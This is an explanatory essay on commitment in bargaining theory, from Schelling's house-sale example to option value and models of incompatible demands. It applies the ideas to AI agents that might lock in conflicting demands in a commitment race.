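# The option value of delaying commitment when an agent does not know its counterparts

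## Commitments, incompatible demands and the value of waiting

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step that removes an agent's ability to act otherwise later, or attaches a heavy penalty to doing so. A union leader makes a commitment when she stakes her job on a wage figure, and a company makes one when it sends out a negotiator with fixed orders and no way to contact headquarters. Agents take such steps to influence a counterpart, another agent with whom they must divide something or settle a dispute. They usually commit to a demand, which is the smallest share of the disputed good that they will accept. If an agent cannot lower its demand, the counterpart has to choose between the remainder and no deal, and the remainder is normally better.

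Both sides can commit, however. Two agents make incompatible commitments when their binding demands add up to more than there is to divide. The result is conflict, an outcome every party likes less than some available settlement. A long strike that ends at a wage both sides would have accepted beforehand is a conflict in this sense, and so is a war over a province the two countries could have shared.

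An agent can also stay flexible by delaying its commitment. It can then choose its best response to any demand it has seen, and so avoid making an incompatible one. The risk is that its counterpart will use the delay to commit first. Economists have long asked whether an agent that cares only about its own share does better by committing early or by waiting, and researchers studying how advanced AI systems might bargain with one another have returned to the question.

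### How giving up a choice can strengthen a position

The American economist Schelling (1956) made the classic argument for binding oneself in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale. But at any such price, at least one of them would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it, so nothing in the situation determines the price. Each concedes only once they believe the other will not.

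The buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. He can show the seller the bet and truthfully say that he will not go higher, leaving the seller to take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer benefits because he has made himself worse off at every price above $16,000. Schelling writes of this paradox that "weakness is often strength" in bargaining.

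Schelling spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote this idea down, and he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he kept seeing it at work there. In one of his examples, union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 persuade their members that close to $2 is within reach and that only incompetent negotiators would come back with less. The officials then cannot accept $1.60 even if they want to. In another, an American delegation negotiates under a statute that Congress will not reconvene to change, so its partners know that pressing it for more is useless.

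Whoever commits first has the advantage. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", he wins, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart".

### Chicken and the Nash demand game

Game theorists often reduce this situation to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each must either swerve or go straight. The table gives one set of payoffs, with driver A's number first.

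| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver most prefers to go straight while the other swerves, and least prefers a crash. The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither driver randomises, one where A goes straight and B swerves, and one where the roles are reversed. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium occurs, but a commitment can. If A speeds up until stopping is impossible, and B realises it, B can only choose between swerving for 2 and crashing for 0, so B swerves and A gets 7. Schelling used a term from accident law to describe this, saying that A has left B the "last clear chance" to prevent the crash. If both drivers speed up at once, neither can prevent the crash, and both get 0.

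Chicken allows only two moves, but most disputes are about how much each side gets. The Nash demand game covers that case. Two parties each name a share of, say, 100 units without seeing the other's figure. If the figures add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it named; otherwise both get nothing. If one party names 40, the other's best reply is 60, since 61 would get it nothing and 59 would give up a unit. Every pair that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, including 99 and 1. Both parties naming 100 is also an equilibrium, because neither could gain by asking for less.

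An agent in this game therefore knows what to do once it knows the counterpart's demand, but has very little basis for choosing before then. In 1953 Nash introduced some uncertainty from outside the players and used the result to support an efficient division between rational bargainers. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) contrasts this with Schelling's view that real doubt about what the other side is about to demand creates a severe risk of impasse. Schelling's doubt is about the counterpart, so better knowledge of the rules does not remove it.

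Chlaß and Miettinen also analyse a variant in which a proposer and a responder have 12 euros to divide. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 and the responder gets nothing. Both may first commit, simultaneously, to a minimum share. They then see each other's commitments, and the proposer makes a final offer. For a self-interested proposer, committing to more than 2 is never better than waiting and is sometimes worse. If the responder has committed to 7, a proposer who waited offers 7 and keeps 5. A proposer who committed to 5 also gets 5, but one who committed to 6 has caused an impasse and gets 2.

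So the proposer should wait. But a responder who works this out will expect the proposer to wait, and can then safely commit to 10, which leaves the proposer with 2, no more than an impasse would have paid. Waiting was the best answer to anything the responder might have done, and the responder's confidence in it is what made the largest demand safe. (The people who played this game for money were gentler. Responders mostly committed to somewhere near half, and so did proposers, who had nothing to gain by committing at all.)

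### Irrevocable, visible and credible

Schelling's buyer needed the bet to be binding, and he needed the seller to know about it in time and to believe that he would act on it. A commitment can have some of these properties without the others.

How irrevocable a commitment is depends in practice on how much it would cost to undo. The house bet could be undone for a modest sum. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a little money to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third party then has a reason to agree, which frees the buyer to pay more. Schelling's remedy was to make the third party hard to reach, or to bet with so many people that getting them all to release the buyer would cost more than it was worth.

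Whether a commitment is visible depends on what the counterpart knows and when. Schelling imagined his "cross my heart" society bargaining by post, where an offer binds its author on signature but reaches the other side only days later. If two letters with incompatible final demands cross, there is no sale, even though both demands are sincere and each writer would have believed the other's letter had it arrived in time. Schelling calls a binding step that the counterpart cannot see "a needless surrender of flexibility". He also noticed that someone known to be unreachable by letter may have an advantage, because no message can deter that person from committing and everyone else has to allow for this. If all parties recognise that letters may cross, they have a reason to hesitate before signing.

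A commitment is credible if the counterpart believes the agent will do what it is supposedly bound to do. An agent can be credible without actually being bound. Schelling observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, though he could walk away at any moment. Conversely, a negotiator whose orders cannot change may still fail to convince the other side, because it suspects a loophole or cannot make sense of the orders. The other side will then hold out for concessions the negotiator cannot make.

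### Option value

The separate literature on the benefits of waiting began with decisions that involve no opponent. Option value, in the sense relevant to bargaining, is what an agent gains by keeping a choice open until it has learned more.

Suppose a company can build a plant for $100 million. In a year it will learn whether the plant is worth $180 million or $60 million, which are equally likely. If it builds today, its expected profit is $20 million, the average value of $120 million minus the $100 million cost. If it waits, it will build only if the plant is worth $180 million. It then has an equal chance of making $80 million or nothing, so its expected profit is $40 million. The option value is the $20 million difference, and the company should wait as long as a year's delay costs it less than that.

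Waiting helps in this example only because the news could change the decision and the decision is hard to reverse. If the plant were worth $110 million even in the bad case, the company would build either way, and waiting would add nothing. If the company could sell an unwanted plant back for the full $100 million, it could build at once, return the plant on bad news, and expect the same $40 million as it would by waiting.

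A bargaining commitment easily meets both conditions. It is irreversible by design, and knowing the counterpart's demand would often change which commitment is worth making. But while the value of the company's plant is the same whether or not the company waits for the news, a counterpart's demand may well depend on whether the counterpart expects the agent to wait, as the responder's claim to 10 of the 12 euros did.

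### Why the question arises for AI systems

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make commitments of this kind. They rely instead on reputation, public opinion and law, most of which are unreliable. One of the better devices he listed was a bargaining agent whose instructions are visible to the other side and difficult or impossible to change. Few human agents fit that description for long, but software might.

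In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers how AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's) might make credible commitments. An AGI could let a counterpart inspect copies of it until the counterpart was satisfied about which commitments were in place. Two AGIs could also build a successor system whose goal was to carry out a treaty between them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni considers a more modest approach, in which an AI deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

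Current AI systems have parts of this ability. Language models can already write programs that read an opponent's program and act on what they find there, and in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code. An AI agent's word alone is less reliable; *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that agents make to their users and cannot deliver. Engineers are working on enforcement from outside the agent. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that a written agreement cannot make an agent comply. They propose software that blocks any action the agent has not proved to be within the agreed terms, and both parties can check this software before they sign. Designers also treat the properties of a commitment separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists devices that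 bind an agent, methods for verifying its claims, and periods during which the parties can still cancel a deal as distinct safeguards.

Clifton points out that however credible their commitments are, agents will sometimes have to make them while unsure what others have committed to. DiGiovanni gives an example in an agenda published in April 2026, according to the *Summer Update 2026* of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Because each AI can verify the other's lock-in only after a delay, both may lock in 60% before either learns of the other's demand. The successors then hold irrevocable claims to 120% of the resource, even though either demand would be credible to anyone who inspected it.

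DiGiovanni doubts that an escape clause, such as demanding 60% unless the other AI turns out to have made an incompatible commitment, is enough to solve the problem of incompatible demands. Each AI may reason that a counterpart who sees the clause will exploit it by demanding more, since a high demand would make the AI back down. It may therefore prefer to keep its own demand unconditional.

Suppose one of the two AIs has not yet committed to a demand, and a fight would leave each side with less than 40% of the resource's value. If this AI commits to 60% while its counterpart is still free, and the counterpart sees this in time, the counterpart's best response is to accept 40%. If the counterpart has already committed to 60%, the same commitment starts a fight. The AI's choice depends heavily on how likely it thinks each case is, and on its fear of committing second, which can draw both AIs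 into a commitment race. If it waits, it can still accept 40% when it sees that the counterpart has committed to 60%, or reach a better division with a counterpart that has not committed. But a counterpart that expects it to wait has good reason to commit to 60% or more.

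## The calculation an uncertain agent faces

An invented example shows how likely it must be that the counterpart has already bound itself before waiting is the better choice.

### Binding to 60 or waiting

An agent and its counterpart must divide 100 units. With probability *p*, the counterpart is already bound to a demand of 60. Otherwise it is flexible and will accept a binding demand of up to 60 if it sees one. The agent can bind itself to 60 now, before it knows which kind of counterpart it faces, or wait and find out.

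If it binds, it gets 60 from a flexible counterpart. Against a bound one, it gets none of the 100 units and also loses *c*, the damage that conflict does to what it already had. On average it gets

60(1 − *p*) − *cp*.

If it waits, it gives up the chance to bind first. It splits evenly with a flexible counterpart and accepts 40 from a bound one, so on average it gets

50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*.

Waiting therefore costs 10 units when the counterpart is flexible and saves 40 + *c* when it is bound. Binding is better only if 10(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*(40 + *c*), which means

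*p* < 10/(50 + *c*).

If the agent loses only the prize in a conflict, it should bind as long as the chance of meeting a bound counterpart is below 20%. The threshold falls to 10% if the agent also loses 50 units in a conflict, and to 5% if it loses 150. With the 50-unit loss, each conflict leaves the agent 90 units worse off than waiting would have, and each success leaves it 10 units better off, so binding beats waiting only if there are more than nine successes for every conflict.

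Other numbers work the same way. Let *d* be the agent's own demand, *D* the demand of a bound counterpart, and *s* the share that the agent gets from a flexible counterpart if it waits. When *d* and *D* add up to more than 100, the agent should bind only if

(1 − *p*)(*d* − *s*) > *p*(100 − *D* + *c*).

If conflict costs 50, the threshold rises from 10% to 12.5% when the counterpart is bound to 80 instead of 60. Colliding with the greedier counterpart loses the agent less, because waiting would have got the agent only 20. Demanding less can also make binding harder to justify. An agent that binds to 55 still collides with a demand of 60 and gains only 5 when it succeeds, so its threshold drops to about 5%. A lower demand makes binding safer only if it is low enough to be compatible with what the counterpart may have demanded.

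### When the agent may miss the commitment

Now suppose that a waiting agent notices a counterpart's commitment only with probability *a*. When it misses one, it takes the counterpart for a flexible one, demands 50 and collides. Waiting then prevents only a fraction *a* of the collisions that binding would cause, and binding is better if

10(1 − *p*) > *p*·*a*(40 + *c*).

With a loss of 50 from conflict and a 50% chance of noticing, the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%, because waiting gives the agent less warning and is therefore worth less.

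If an agent demands 50 whenever it sees nothing, the formula also implies that an agent with no chance of noticing anything should always bind. But demanding 50 is a poor policy for an agent that knows how much it misses. Such an agent could ask for 40 instead, which is compatible with both kinds of counterpart. A certain 40 is better than binding to 60 once *p* exceeds 20/(60 + *c*), which is again about 18% for a conflict cost of 50. Poor information therefore can't raise a careful agent's threshold above that level.

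### When the counterpart could have made one of several demands

The agent will often also be unsure which demand a bound counterpart has made, and this affects what it should bind to. Suppose that 80% of counterparts are flexible and the other 20% are bound to 50. Binding to 50 is compatible with all of them and earns 50 for certain. Binding to 60 earns 60 from flexible counterparts but leads to conflict with bound ones, so if conflict has a payoff of −50, it earns 38 on average.

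If the demands are spread out around the same average, with 10% of counterparts bound to 40 and 10% to 60, binding to 50 earns 40 on average, because it collides with the demand of 60. Binding to 60 collides with the same counterparts and gets more from all the others, so it earns 49. Binding to 40 avoids every collision and earns 40. If the loss from conflict is 150 instead, binding to 60 earns 39 and binding to 50 earns 30, so the cautious demand of 40 becomes the best one.

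The spread thus raises or lowers the best demand depending on the size of the loss from conflict, but in these cases it always makes waiting better than binding. An agent that waits and learns the counterpart's demand averages 50 in every case. Before the spread, binding to 50 did equally well. Afterwards, the best binding demand earns 1 unit less than waiting if the loss from conflict is 50, and 10 units less if it is 150.

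When many demands are possible, the agent can consider the effect of demanding one more unit. It gains that unit if the two sides still reach agreement, but if the larger demand causes conflict, it loses its whole share plus *c*. If a demand of 50 is almost sure to succeed and *c* is also 50, demanding another unit is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of conflict by less than about one percentage point. Clifton makes the related point that an agent's beliefs about its counterpart's possible demands affect how wide a range of settlements it should commit to accepting.

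### Irreversible choices without an opponent

Economists developed the theory behind this comparison in the 1970s, for decisions that involve no counterpart. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that permanently changes the environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner might replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and build if the total is positive. Henry showed that such a planner will make irreversible choices too often, even if it is indifferent to risk, because the averages leave out the chance to decide later, when the planner knows more.

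Economists call the missing item quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, models a planner who can develop a piece of land now, which settles its use for two periods, or preserve it and choose again in the second period, once the uncertainty has gone. A planner who expects to learn values the second period at the average of the best results in each possible future. One who ignores learning values it at the average result of the single choice that is best on average. Quasi-option value is the first figure minus the second, and it is never negative.

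The table applies this to the bargaining example, with a conflict cost of 50. An agent that waits without learning must make the same demand of every counterpart. The last column gives its average result from the better of the two demands, 40 and 50.

| Chance that the counterpart is bound | Bind to 60 now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54.5 | 49.5 | 45 |
| 10% | 49 | 49 | 40 |
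| 20% | 38 | 48 | 40 |

The quasi-option value is the gap between the last two columns, or 4.5, 9 and 8 units. It is positive in every row, yet in the top row the agent should bind at once. Being able to learn makes waiting more valuable, but the agent still has to compare that value with what it gets by binding.

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment uses a different measure. They take what a firm can earn if it is allowed to postpone its decision and subtract what it could earn if it had to decide now. The two measures agree in the bottom row, where both are 8. In the top row, the quasi-option value is 4.5, but Dixit and Pindyck's measure is zero because the agent would bind immediately even if it could postpone. Fisher argues that the measures are formally equivalent, but Fisher's algebra cancels terms as though the agent would wait in both comparisons, which is true only when binding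 now is already unattractive.

The test for when to bind has nearly the same form as a rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980). Under that rule, an investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the loss from delay exceeds the probability that the commitment is a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the bargaining example, the loss from delay is 10(1 − *p*), the probability of a mistake is *p*, and its size is 40 + *c*.

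Bernanke also showed that the benefit of waiting depends only on the possible bad news. The company considering a $100 million plant gained $20 million by waiting, because it avoided a 50% chance of wasting $40 million. If a successful plant had been worth $300 million instead of $180 million, the gain would still have been $20 million, since the company could build a year later in either case. In an experiment reported in *Investment under Uncertainty*, students and professional traders behaved broadly as the theory predicts.

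A bargainer cannot easily ignore the possibility that its counterpart is uncommitted, because by the time it learns this, it may have lost the chance to commit first. The more it could have gained by committing first, the greater the loss from waiting.

### Why free information cannot hurt an agent deciding alone

If gathering information used no time, money or other resources, an agent with no opponent could never expect to do worse by gathering it before acting. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson.

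The bottom row of the table shows the idea of the proof. An agent that has already decided to wait, but will learn nothing, does best by asking every counterpart for 40. If it can tell the two kinds of counterpart apart, it can still ask both for 40, so it cannot do worse. It does better by asking the flexible ones for 50, which raises its average to 48. The general proof repeats this step for every possible observation. The best action given an observation does at least as well as any single action chosen in advance. The gain is zero only if one action is best whatever the agent sees.

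Blackwell's theorem, which dates from the early 1950s, extends the result to imperfect signals. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that if one signal is a noisy version of another, every Bayesian decision-maker will value the cleaner signal at least as much, whatever its prior beliefs and potential losses. An agent that spots half of all commitments has a noisy version of the signal that an agent that spots them all has. The theorem applies to a single decision-maker. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that in a game between two players, extra information can leave its recipient worse off.

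Even for a lone agent, Good's proof holds only under certain conditions. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that looking must take no money or time, cause no missed opportunities, and have no effect on the facts that decide whether an action succeeds. The agent must also maximise expected utility and learn from its observation exactly which of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true.

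They give an example in which the last condition fails. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. An observer who glances at it can place the hand only to within one step, so if it points at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so the observer thinks an even number more likely, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, and loses. If the hand is at an even position, two of the three candidates are odd, so the observer bets on odd and loses again. Anyone who looks will buy the losing bet, so someone who foresees this should refuse to look.

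The example works only if the observer cannot tell exactly what evidence they have received, since otherwise they could work out where the hand was. Philosophers dispute whether perception works this way. Ordinary noise, such as a known chance of missing a counterpart's commitment, does not cause the problem.

In practice, the agent may also use its information badly. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that better information can harm a decision-maker who follows a fixed rule that is not optimal. For example, suppose a waiting agent concedes at any sign of a commitment, and sees such signs in every bound counterpart and in 30% of flexible ones. If only 2% of counterparts are bound and conflict loses it 50 units, this agent averages about 46.9 units. It would have averaged 48 by ignoring the signs and always demanding 50. DiGiovanni proposes testing language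 models for the more basic failure of committing without first looking into ways to limit the harm from conflict, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The agent may also be unable to narrow *p* to a single number, only to a range such as 5% to 30%. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with such imprecise beliefs, given the plausible theories of how they should decide.

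### Assumptions behind the thresholds

The 10% threshold assumes that every flexible counterpart sees the agent's commitment in time and yields. If even a few do not, an agent that is sure it is moving first may still do better to wait. Suppose that no counterpart is bound, but some miss the agent's commitment and demand 50, which leads to conflict. If the agent loses 50 in a conflict, binding is better than waiting only when more than about 91% of counterparts notice the commitment and yield. If it loses 150, the figure is about 95%.

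The value of waiting also depends on timing. If the agent could confirm that its counterpart was free and still bind to 60 before the counterpart committed, it would lose nothing by waiting, and waiting would beat binding blindly whenever *p* was above zero. In the example, waiting loses 10 units because the agent gives up the chance to bind first.

The commitment also has to be hard to undo. If the agent could escape for a fee of 10, a flexible counterpart that knew about the fee could hold out for 50 and expect the agent to pay the fee rather than keep its commitment. Without that response, being able to pay the fee after a collision and accept 40 would make binding the better choice for any *p* below 50%.

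The agent in the example cares only about its average number of units. A risk-averse agent would put more weight on the collisions and bind less often. Attitudes to time can also matter. In the investment literature, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open can fail for someone with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning someone reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

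The share that flexible agents would agree on may also change while they wait. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers, each with an equal chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources while the other gets 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer 5,000 each. But they have to agree before they know who would win, because the eventual winner would no longer want to share.

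Finally, the calculation treats *p* as the same whether the agent binds or waits. Arrow and Fisher could make the equivalent assumption about land, which does not react to a planner's delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning, because the information arrives with time whether or not the land is developed. But Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that want to commit as soon as possible, and such a counterpart may use the delay to bind itself.

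## How rational bargainers lock in incompatible demands

So far, the chance that the counterpart is already bound has been a fixed number that the agent has to estimate. But an equally capable counterpart will make the same calculation, and whether it binds itself will depend on what it expects the agent to do. In several economic models, two such bargainers foresee that their demands may conflict, weigh that risk correctly, and still bind themselves to incompatible demands.

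### Not knowing what it will cost to back down

Crawford built the first formal model of this kind in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), and Dutta uses a close variant in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011). Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each chooses whether to stick to its own or back down and accept what the other's demand leaves. Backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole prize. Each bargainer learns its own cost only after making its demand, and does not learn the other's. A bargainer that draws the high cost is in effect committed, and if both draw it, they end up in conflict.

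Crawford showed that when the chance of a high cost is small, every equilibrium includes some risk of conflict. In Dutta's variant, this holds whenever that chance is below one half.

The calculation is simplest when both sides know how much each would lose by backing down before either does so. Dutta finds the same dividing line in this case. Public disputes often work this way. When the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill, neither could tell which way public opinion would swing. Hazare then attracted so many supporters that retreating would have ruined his credibility, and the government backed down.

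Suppose two bargainers each plan to claim 50 of 100 units, and each has a 20% chance of drawing a high cost of backing down. If one demands nearly everything instead, there is a 16% chance that it will be stuck with its demand while its counterpart can back down, and it will gain about 50 units. There is a 4% chance that both will be stuck, and it will lose the 50 units it would have had. Otherwise, it can back down freely and take the 50 units its counterpart left. The larger demand is therefore worth making, as it is whenever the chance of a high cost is below one half. The counterpart has the same incentive, so the even split is not an equilibrium. Any other compatible division gives one side less than 50 units, and that side has even more to gain by raising its demand.

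When high costs are more likely than not, moderate demands can be stable, but Dutta finds that an equilibrium with conflict still exists. The probability of conflict in that equilibrium is the chance that both sides draw the high cost, which is 81% if each draws it 90% of the time.

### When binding is cheap

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) gave bargainers a more direct choice. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand. If only one commits, it gets its demand and the other takes the remainder. If both commit to incompatible demands, neither gets anything. If both stay flexible, they divide the prize in a way they know in advance.

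Ellingsen and Miettinen narrow down the possible demands by repeatedly eliminating strategies that a rational bargainer would never use. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) summarises the argument. For example, suppose the prize is 100 units, two flexible bargainers split it evenly, and binding oneself to a demand costs 2 units.

Committing to a demand of 50 or less is never worthwhile. Against a flexible counterpart, it brings at most 48, while staying flexible brings 50. Against a committed counterpart, a flexible agent already gets everything the counterpart leaves, so a binding demand could not get it more and would use up 2 units.

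Both sides can work this out, so each knows that a counterpart that commits will demand more than 50. No demand between 50 and 100 then makes sense either. Instead of committing to 80, an agent could use a lottery that commits it to 100 with probability 80% and otherwise leaves it flexible. Against a flexible counterpart, demanding 80 yields 78 units, while the lottery yields 88.4 on average. Against a committed counterpart, demanding 80 always leads to conflict, and the agent loses the 2 units it spent to commit. The lottery leads to conflict only 80% of the time, so its average loss is at most 1.6. Demanding 80 is no safer than demanding all 100, because both conflict with any commitment above 50, and it yields less when it succeeds.

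Each side is left with two options, and the table gives the payoffs, with A's number first.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 0, 98 |
| **A commits to 100** | 98, 0 | −2, −2 |

This game is a version of Chicken with three equilibria. In two of them, one side commits to demanding the whole prize while the other stays flexible and gets nothing. In the third, both randomise, each committing with probability 96%, which makes the other indifferent between committing and staying flexible. Conflict then occurs about 92% of the time, and each side averages 2 units from a prize of 100.

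When both sides randomise, they do better if committing is costly. At a cost of 10 units, each commits with probability 80%, conflict falls to 64%, and each side averages 10 units. As the cost shrinks towards zero, conflict becomes almost certain. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded from this pattern that, even if the parties are free to compensate each other, the only viable alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one side has far more authority than the other.

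### Attempts that may fail

If attempts to commit sometimes fail, the two lopsided equilibria disappear. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the agent flexible, with its 2 units already spent. As long as this cost is low enough, both sides try to claim everything, and no other outcome survives the elimination of dominated strategies. Conflict occurs whenever both attempts succeed, which happens with probability *q*². The table gives the results for two values of *q*.

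| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of conflict | Average for each side if both try | Average for an agent that stays flexible while its counterpart tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 35.5 | 25 |

Both sides would average 50 if neither tried, but an agent that expects its counterpart to try still does better by trying too. When *q* is 0.9, the counterpart's attempt has a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, an agent whose own attempt succeeds gets 100 instead of 50. Trying therefore adds an expected 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 = 4.5 units, more than the 2 units it costs. If the counterpart's attempt succeeds, the agent loses nothing further by colliding, because a counterpart that demands everything would have left it nothing anyway.

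In the earlier example, by contrast, the bound counterpart demanded 60, so an agent that waited could still get 40 and avoid the damage from conflict. Ellingsen and Miettinen's result depends on the agent having nothing to save by waiting. Suppose a collision also destroyed 10 units of what each side already had. With *q* at 0.9, an agent that tried to commit against a counterpart doing the same would gain 4.5 units, as before, but lose 8.1 on average through conflict. Its best reply would again be to stay flexible, and the lopsided equilibria would return. Unavoidable conflict therefore describes a failed sale, where the parties walk away, better than it describes a war.

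The cost of binding must also be very low if attempts are very reliable. At *q* = 0.99, the counterpart is so unlikely to fail that trying is worth only about half a unit. Within these limits, the result contradicts the common expectation that well-informed, rational parties will find an efficient deal. In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a review of the research since 2000, Miettinen (2022) calls this the key finding.

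### Commitments that can be undone

Ellingsen and Miettinen's bargainers cannot back out of a commitment once their attempt to make it has succeeded. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) had earlier studied bargainers that can back out, at a known penalty that grows with the amount they concede. His model has a single equilibrium, in which the parties reach an efficient agreement and a bargainer gets a larger share if each further concession adds more to its penalty.

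Known penalties for backing down prevent deadlock because an excessive demand gives the other side more reason to hold firm. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) shows this with a simpler model in which both sides make a demand and then choose once whether to back down. Suppose that each side incurs a penalty of one unit for every unit it concedes, and that B intends to demand 80 out of 100. If A foresees this, it can demand 50, which puts the total 30 over the prize. If A backed down, it would get the 20 that B left but incur a penalty of 30, a net loss of 10, so A will hold firm. If B backs down, it gets 50 and incurs a penalty of 30, which leaves it 20 instead of nothing, so B will give way.

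In equilibrium, the two demands add up to 100, and each side gets between a third and two thirds of the total. If backing down carries a penalty of nine units for every unit conceded, each side gets between about 47 and 53. When commitments are nearly impossible to undo, these bargainers therefore split the total almost evenly.

In a later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) lets bargainers make new demands after an impasse. They agree immediately if they can be relied on to renegotiate any plan that would leave both worse off. Without that assumption, they may delay agreement for a limited time, for example by opening with extreme demands and gradually softening them.

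Commitments that expire quickly can also prevent conflict. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies two parties that take turns making offers. Before each offer, both may commit to a minimum share, but the commitments lapse if the round ends without a deal. As in the game with 12 euros, the proposer does best not to commit. The responder takes advantage of this by committing to the largest share that the proposer would still rather grant than wait for another round, and they agree at once. If a one-round delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, commitments cost almost nothing and many rounds remain, the first proposer gets about 47% and the responder about 53%. Without commitments, these shares are reversed.

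In 2014, Ellingsen and Miettinen considered an intermediate case in which commitments last beyond a single round but decay at random. This produces a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other's commitment will lapse first. If each commitment had a 10% chance of lapsing each month, for example, the first lapse would take a little over five months on average, and 28% of the time both parties would still be bound after six months. The bargainers eventually reach a deal, but the delay reduces its value to them.

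### When a larger demand makes the other side firmer

In Crawford's model, the cost of backing down is either zero or prohibitively high. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta also considers costs anywhere in between, and assumes that both sides learn them almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. Conflict then becomes much rarer, because an agent that demands more also makes its counterpart less likely to back down. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and A is sure to stick to its demand. If A demands 60, B will back down if its cost of doing so is below 40. If A demands 90, B will back down only if its cost is below 10. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, by contrast, a demand for everything is just as likely to succeed as a modest one.

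If both sides face the same uncertain cost, Dutta finds no conflict at all. When the cost is low enough for either of them to retreat, the one with the clearly larger demand does so. Each bargainer therefore wants to demand less than the other, and incompatible demands cannot last. If the two costs are independent, conflict is possible only when low costs are common enough. (Formally, the costs must fail to stochastically dominate a uniform distribution, one in which every value is equally likely.)

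The slight error with which the two sides learn the costs is essential to avoiding conflict. Both may have low enough costs to retreat, but each would prefer the other to do it. The error determines which of them gives way. Dutta gives an example in which the parties learn the costs perfectly and conflict returns.

Some public commitments hardly bind at all. In May 2015, during negotiations with Greece's creditors, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras assured Greeks that there was no chance of his government backing down on pensions and labour rules. In July he signed a preliminary agreement for an 86 billion euro rescue that violated almost all of his "red lines". Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* models negotiators whose attempts to commit usually fail. They still try, because their opening positions affect the eventual compromise. Their demands are slightly incompatible, but they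 nearly always reach a deal somewhere in between. If each side's attempt had an independent 5% chance of binding, both would bind, and the negotiation would fail, about once in 400 times.

### When past agreements become the status quo

Pei extends Ellingsen and Miettinen's model to bargainers who divide a new prize in every period. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they made, which is the status quo. They therefore have more reason to resist a counterpart's demands than bargainers who meet only once. A flexible agent whose counterpart demands everything loses today's prize and also starts the next period with a status quo of zero. If the agent had committed to half, the same demand would have led to conflict and the agent would still have lost today's prize, but the old status quo would have survived.

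Without this link between periods, repetition would change nothing, and any bargainer who committed would demand everything. Pei shows that the link allows very patient bargainers with very small commitment costs to both commit to half in almost every period. They seldom stay flexible, because a flexible agent tempts its counterpart to claim the whole prize and use that claim as a precedent.

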